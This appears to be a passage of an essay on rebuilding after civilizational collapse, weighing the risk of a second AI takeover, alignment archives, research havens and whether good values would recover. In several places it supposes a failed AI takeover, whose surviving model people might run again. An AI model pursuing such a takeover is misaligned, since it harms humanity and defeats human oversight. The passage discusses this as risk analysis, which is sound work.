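where the variance measures how far apart the possible risks are. Survival is therefore strong evidence of safety only for people who thought it plausible that the risk was close to 100%. For everyone else, the correction is small.

MacAskill accepted this objection and added that it also reduces the value of work on alignment today, because such work can't help if success is already certain or impossible. He thinks engineered pandemics depend more on chance, so a civilization that survived them once would have less reason to feel safe.

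The same reasoning makes a rerun look worse after a failed AI takeover. Survivors would have learned that alignment was harder than many people had hoped, or that their society was bad at it. If a failed takeover is nine times as likely in the 18% case as in the 2% case, they should raise the probability they assign to the 18% case to 90%, which raises their estimate of the rerun risk to 16.4%.

### Keeping alignment knowledge or discovering it again

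MacAskill expects a collapse to destroy most alignment knowledge. Nearly all of it is in digital files, and few of those would outlast a long power failure. Much of the rest is tacit knowledge about which training methods worked and how to interpret a model's odd behaviour. Many survivors would know how to farm, but very few would have worked on alignment. If the field had 2,000 researchers and a disaster killed 99% of people at random, about 20 researchers would survive, and they would probably be scattered and busy finding food.

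Some commenters were more hopeful about the files, because copying them is almost free and people could keep moving them to new disks while they still had computers. One doubted that a lack of alignment papers would ever hold survivors back.

Salib argues that survivors might not need to preserve knowledge of how to align AI if they could rediscover it. Some current alignment methods are similar to the methods that make AI capable. For example, developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, both to improve the model's reasoning and to make it behave well. A civilization that had worked out how to build capable AI might therefore already know most of what it needed to align it. But nobody knows whether these methods will work on AI far more capable than people. If they work only on weaker systems, a rebuilt civilization could rediscover them and become just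 as overconfident as the first.

Survivors' descendants would also look hard for old knowledge. Matt Putz, a visiting scholar at the research organization Forethought, points out that a lost civilization more advanced than our own would fascinate today's historians, and that investors would pay a great deal to learn which technologies would succeed. By the time people were close to building advanced AI, they could afford to decipher old storage media.

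A collapsed civilization wouldn't need alignment research until it could build powerful computers, and by then it could also build the microscopes and software to read data stored in glass. This answers part of MacAskill's case, since he doubts that such a civilization would have these tools, though it's true that it would lack them at first. The research would only have to be stored on something that lasts much longer than a disk.

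Putz adds that a rebuilt civilization would know early on that the previous one had built something like advanced AI, which would change how governments approached it. That knowledge could also speed up AI's redevelopment. The first time, most investors ignored neural networks for decades. Descendants who knew that these networks had worked might start funding them as soon as they had computers.

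Dangerous AI could return very soon after a disaster if enough machines survived. Developers of *open-weight* models publish the files of numbers that define the trained model, and many people keep copies. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at four bits each, takes up 500 gigabytes and fits on one ordinary hard disk. Running it takes far more equipment, but a group with a few working servers and a generator could do it within weeks of the disaster.

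One commenter imagined survivors using an advanced model to work out how to preserve it, first by moving it to longer-lasting media and later by making just enough new chips to keep it running. This would be an excellent outcome if the model were aligned. After a failed takeover, though, the surviving models might include the one that caused the disaster, and people desperate for technical help might be tempted to run it.

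### Should an archive include AI research?

An archivist could save everything about AI, leave out the methods for building it, or save mainly alignment research. The risk depends mainly on how much knowledge of building AI survives relative to knowledge of aligning it, so saving more is not always safer. The worst archive would teach people how to build highly capable AI and nothing about how to align it.

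As an invented example, suppose a rebuilt civilization with no old knowledge of AI would need 40 years after its first computers to build dangerous AI and 50 to learn how to align it.

| What people inherit | Years to dangerous AI | Years to learn alignment | Years to spare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about AI | 40 | 50 | −10 |
| Alignment research only | 40 | 30 | 10 |
| Everything, if ideas set the pace | 15 | 25 | −10 |
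| Everything, if chips set the pace | 38 | 25 | 13 |

The bottom row illustrates a counterargument from the discussion of MacAskill's draft, that knowing how to build AI also helps with safety work because researchers can train small models and test alignment methods on them. If people had to wait for better chips anyway, this knowledge would hardly speed up the development of dangerous AI, and they could work on safety while they waited.

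History gives some support to the argument that a lack of advanced chips would delay AI. Researchers popularized the main method for training neural networks in 1986, but the networks didn't win the leading image-recognition contest until 2012, when faster chips and much larger datasets were available. A second chip industry would probably take decades to develop too. But people who already knew what the chips were for would have a strong reason to hurry, so the delay might be shorter than it was the first time.

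Leaving AI methods out of an archive would be hard. One commenter thought the most important ideas would fit into a small book. Machine learning textbooks are in thousands of libraries, and GitHub's film archive in Svalbard already holds the code of popular AI software. The most valuable knowledge may be that training a large network on huge amounts of text works at all, and anyone who remembered chatbots would know that. An archive that explained what went wrong with AI would also reveal that people had built it.

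Alignment research is also hard to separate from the rest of AI research. A paper on training a model with people's ratings explains how to make the model more helpful as well as safer.

A reasonable compromise would be to add alignment research to every general archive but not pay to preserve detailed recipes for training the largest models. Survivors could do without those recipes for a long time, and little else in the archive depends on them. Whether to preserve trained models is harder to decide. MacAskill suggests preserving copies of aligned systems, though he thinks it would be technically tricky. Someone would first have to be sure that the systems were aligned, and a mistake could be disastrous for people who trusted the archive.

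### Alignment archives and havens

In 2022 a pseudonymous donor proposed storing alignment research around the world and preparing places where researchers could continue it after a global catastrophe. The donor wanted to use the alignment papers and posts that the research group EleutherAI was already collecting to train language models. Volunteers would receive small grants to hide "alignment backup kits" in safe places. A basic kit would hold only work from before the collapse, while an advanced one would let people add to that work.

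The kits could be cheap. Printing ten thousand 20-page papers would cost about $6,000 at three cents a page. Readers also suggested saving offline copies of the main discussion forums for phones and carving a summary on stone tablets. One reader put the price of gravestone lettering at about £1.95 a character, so a 10,000-character summary would cost about £19,500.

Alignment papers would make a poor textbook, because researchers write for colleagues who know the models under discussion and rarely describe what they tried without success. Survivors would need what MacAskill calls an "alignment textbook for the dark age". It would have to explain the problem to readers who had never used a chatbot, list the methods that failed, and describe the disaster. Authors should write it before a disaster, while they can still check it against working models. If AI systems had done much of the research,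 survivors would also want to know which parts people had verified.

To estimate what an archive is worth, take MacAskill's example with a rerun risk of 20%. If the archive lowered that risk to 18%, and had a 30% chance of surviving and reaching the right readers, it would reduce the total risk by

0.95 × 0.10 × 0.02 × 0.30 = 0.00057

or roughly 0.06 percentage points. That is a small benefit, but a few thousand dollars is also a very small cost.

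The havens would be much more expensive. Organizers would buy land in advance, settle some people there, and list researchers to bring in when a threat arose. The site would need enough farmland or fishing to produce a surplus, and should be far from cities but within reach of transport. It would need firm rules on who could join, because too many arrivals could starve everyone. The donor expected any progress to stay private, since publicity could attract too many people.

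Even a successful haven could support few researchers. If 80% of its workers had to farm, as in many preindustrial societies, a haven with 100 workers would have 20 for all other work, including medicine, repairs and teaching. Two or three might be free to study alignment. Once their computers failed, they would have to work mostly on theory and train successors for generations without any AI to test their ideas on. Much of what people know about alignment comes from experiments on models, so a haven would probably do more good by teaching people to understand the archive than by adding to it.

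### Would the next society have worse values?

The outcome of developing advanced AI again would also depend on who governed. A government that answered to its citizens might handle AI differently from a dictatorship, and either might use it to make its own values permanent.

Beckstead set out the case for concern in GiveWell's *The long-term significance of reducing global catastrophic risks* (2015). The past few centuries brought democracy, religious tolerance and the abolition of slavery, and historians don't agree on why. Humanity also has almost no experience of disasters large enough to reverse this progress. Each world war killed less than 5% of the world's population by most estimates, and the Black Death, which killed a far larger share, came before the rapid progress began. Beckstead therefore argues that we can't be confident of a full recovery from a much larger loss. If progress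 stalled for a long time, an authoritarian regime might take over and use advanced technology to stay in power permanently. Beckstead still guesses that full recovery is considerably more likely than not.

MacAskill thinks the world is unusually democratic today, so a rebuilt civilization would probably have fewer democracies. He also expects a culture shaped by catastrophe to be less cooperative and less trusting.

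OscarD (2026) argues in *Would democracy and good values recover after civilisational collapse?* that the question is much more open. After a nuclear winter, the best-placed regions would include Australia, New Zealand and southern South America, which are unusually democratic. Survivors there would remember democracy and might want it back. Groups that cooperated might also outlast groups that looted, and if open institutions help economies grow, democracies would have an advantage in the race to industrialize. *Democratic Resilience*, another part of Jehn's literature review, gives this some support. It reports that more participatory societies tended to recover better from major catastrophes, and that democracies have generally handled recent crises better than other governments.

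The geographical argument is weaker for AI disasters. An attack through networks would do the most damage in highly digital countries, many of which are rich democracies, such as Australia.

OscarD also had the AI model Claude score 74 past civilizations and found about four independent origins of democracy, in Greece, India, the Iroquois confederacy and the Mexican state of Tlaxcala. At that rate, 50 independent societies would have a 94% chance of producing at least one democracy. This is weak evidence, as OscarD acknowledges, because the scores are rough and the one democracy might not be the first society to industrialize.

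Any such comparison also depends on whose values count as good. In *odds of recovering values after collapse*, Aldred (2022) asked readers to imagine 100 worlds in which 90% of people die and technology later recovers. One reader guessed that values would be better in 55% of such worlds and worse in 45%. Another thought people had been lucky, because the Nazi or Soviet empire could have dominated the world. A third saw no reason to think the present was better than the alternatives, some of which might have produced fairer economies. OscarD notes that the Romans were probably pleased with their moral progress too, but still finds the case for real progress strong.

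When a rebuilt civilization develops advanced AI may matter more than whether it eventually does. In a comment on OscarD's post, Denkenberger points out that bad values that would otherwise have been temporary could shape advanced AI, which could then make them permanent. A society that took 500 years to rebuild its chip industry would have a long time to recover its institutions first, but a warlord who found working servers and an open-weight model could use AI right away.

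### Whether disaster teaches caution

People who had lived through an AI disaster would surely be more careful with AI, but the people who develop it again might be their distant descendants. MacAskill doubts that the lesson would last, and argues that the 1918 flu did not leave the world better prepared for Covid-19. A commenter disagreed, pointing out that experience with earlier pandemics helped scientists develop Covid-19 vaccines quickly. But they could draw on science and a vaccine industry that had kept working between pandemics, and a collapse could destroy the equivalents for AI.

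Survivors could also draw the wrong lesson from the disaster. If they blamed a foreign country's AI, they might conclude that they should have built a stronger one themselves. OscarD thinks that countries might become more suspicious of each other after a collapse, which would make it harder for them to slow AI development together. Center on Long-Term Risk's *How Would Catastrophic Risks Affect Prospects for Compromise?* treats the degree of compromise between competing groups as a key measure of how a catastrophe affects the long-term future, and considers both good and bad effects.

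Warnings can last for generations when they are specific and easy to follow. After a tsunami in 1933, the Japanese village of Aneyoshi put up a stone inscribed with a warning not to build houses below it. The villagers obeyed, and the 2011 tsunami stopped about 100 metres short of the stone. Other towns on the same coast had similar stones and built on low ground anyway. A warning about AI would be harder to obey, because a country that ignored it could hope to overtake its rivals, whereas a villager who built below the stone gained only a shorter walk to the boats.
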